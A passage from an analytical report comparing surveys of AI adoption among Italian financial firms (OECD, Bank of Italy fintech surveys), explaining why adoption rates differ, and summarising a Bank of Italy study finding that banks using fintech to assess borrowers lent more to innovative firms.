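General-purpose AI was also less established than AI as a whole. Firms reported 713 uses in production and 1,042 in development or testing, whereas for all AI, uses in production outnumbered the others by nearly 1,000. This is partly because the technology is newer. But several firms also told the OECD that returns had been disappointing after early enthusiasm, and that they had put fewer uses into production than planned.

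Of the 142 firms that answered a question on autonomy, 75 percent had AI systems that only supported employees, and 8 percent had systems that acted without human involvement. A firm with several systems could be counted in both groups.

**Suppliers.** 9 percent of firms ran AI without an outside supplier, and 74 percent used cloud services. The OECD asked firms to name up to three providers, and 29 percent of the 288 answers named the same company. If no firm named it more than once, about 84 of the 174 firms using AI, almost half, depended on it to some extent. This is clearer evidence of concentration than the 2023 fintech survey offered.

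### Why the adoption rates differ

| Survey or statement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fintech survey, 2023 | Projects with AI as reference technology | 16.5% |
| Bank of Italy speech, June 2024 | Intermediaries that had adopted AI | 72% |
| Fintech survey, 2025 | Intermediaries with AI in their digital strategy | 79% |
| Unsupervised operators, 2024 | Responding firms that used AI | 60% |
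| OECD survey, 2025 | Responding firms using AI | 39% |
| OECD survey, 2025 | Responding banks using AI | 59% |

The hardest gap to explain is between the 72 percent of intermediaries in 2024 and the OECD's 39 percent a year later. Timing could explain the lower figure only if many firms had stopped using AI, but the Bank's own data show investment growing.

The surveys covered different populations. The fintech survey leaves out insurers and pension funds. Including insurers would have raised its AI adoption rate, and including pension funds would have lowered it. The survey also selects its non-bank intermediaries, while the OECD approached supervised firms in general. Smaller and more conventional firms, which may be less likely to use AI, were therefore more likely to be included in the OECD's figures.

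This probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it. The 2023 fintech survey had about 167 respondents, roughly 100 of them banks. If the speech referred to a similar group and 59 percent of those banks used AI, about nine in ten of the other intermediaries would have had to use it to reach 72 percent overall. That is hard to believe because the OECD found a rate near 30 percent among asset managers.

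The wording of the question probably explains some of the rest. The OECD counted firms currently using AI, whereas "adopted" could include a firm that was still testing it. This distinction can matter a lot. In a French survey of 100 financial firms, which the OECD cites, 90 percent were using AI or planned to use it soon, but only 54 percent had it in production. How each survey counts banking groups may also contribute. The fintech survey counts a group once, so a single AI tool anywhere in the group could make it an adopter. If subsidiaries answered the OECD separately, those without AI would have lowered the OECD's rate.

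Neither headline rate is weighted by firm size, and the OECD's also depends on how many firms answered in each sector. Using the OECD's rates for banks and pension funds, a sample of 100 of each would give an overall rate of about 35 percent, while 150 banks and 50 pension funds would give about 47 percent, even though the rate within each sector is the same. The OECD's rate for banks is therefore more useful than its overall rate for comparison with the Bank's surveys.

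A rate weighted by assets would probably be higher, since large banks have more money and staff for AI. If all ten significant groups use AI, then banks that use it hold most of the system's assets, even if no smaller bank does. The OECD's data on firm size are too incomplete to show whether this is true. Firms that did not disclose their size reported more than two thirds of the uses in production, and large firms reported 47 percent of the rest.

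The figures on governance differ less than they seem. The Bank found that 33 percent of intermediaries had dedicated AI governance, while 16 percent of the OECD's respondents had an explicit AI governance framework. The OECD's figure includes firms that do not use AI and have little reason to write rules for it. If all the firms with a framework were AI users, about 41 percent of the AI users in the OECD's survey would have one.

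### Fintech investment and lending to innovative firms

*Birds of a feather flock together* (Del Prete, Schiaffi and Soggia, 2025), the Bank of Italy study of lending to innovative companies, provides some evidence on whether the technology improves a bank's decisions, which adoption rates don't show. Its information on banks comes from the 2020 edition of the Regional Bank Lending Survey, not from the fintech survey's project data. The 263 banks in the lending survey, which account for almost 90 percent of lending to Italian firms, reported when they first invested in fintech and whether it helped them assess borrowers. The study covers loans from 2010 to 2019.

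The study compares how different banks treated the same firm in the same year. Suppose a start-up borrowed in 2017 from one bank that used fintech to assess borrowers and another that did not. The start-up's prospects and need for money were the same in both cases, so a difference in lending probably came from the banks. *Innovative banks and innovative firms*, a summary of the results by Del Prete, Schiaffi and Soggia, reports that banks using these tools lent innovative firms 8 to 10 percent more. They also charged interest rates 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points lower, which saves 200 to 300 euros a year on a loan of 100,000 euros. All firms that borrowed from these banks, innovative or not, were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to stop having any bank credit.

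The increase in lending appeared only at banks that used fintech to assess borrowers, not at those that had invested in fintech for other purposes. This supports the explanation that better information led to the increase. The results on loan quality also support this explanation, but less firmly. In their summary, Del Prete and colleagues report that loans to innovative firms were almost two percentage points less likely to become non-performing, meaning the borrower was failing to repay. In the abstract of the full paper, they say only that they found no evidence that this likelihood increased.

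Comparing loans to the same firm removes differences between borrowers, but not between banks. Del Prete and colleagues also tracked lending before and after banks invested, which helps to rule out long-standing differences between banks. It does not rule out other changes banks made at the same time, such as hiring loan officers who specialise in start-ups. The comparison of loan amounts also includes only firms that borrow from at least two banks, so it gives little indication of whether these tools help a new company get its first loan.

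Del Prete and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound on the long-run effects, because more banks will adopt the technology. Total lending to innovative firms could grow as the technology spreads. But some of the adopting banks' advantage may come from spotting good start-ups that other banks overlook, and that part would shrink once competitors had the same tools.
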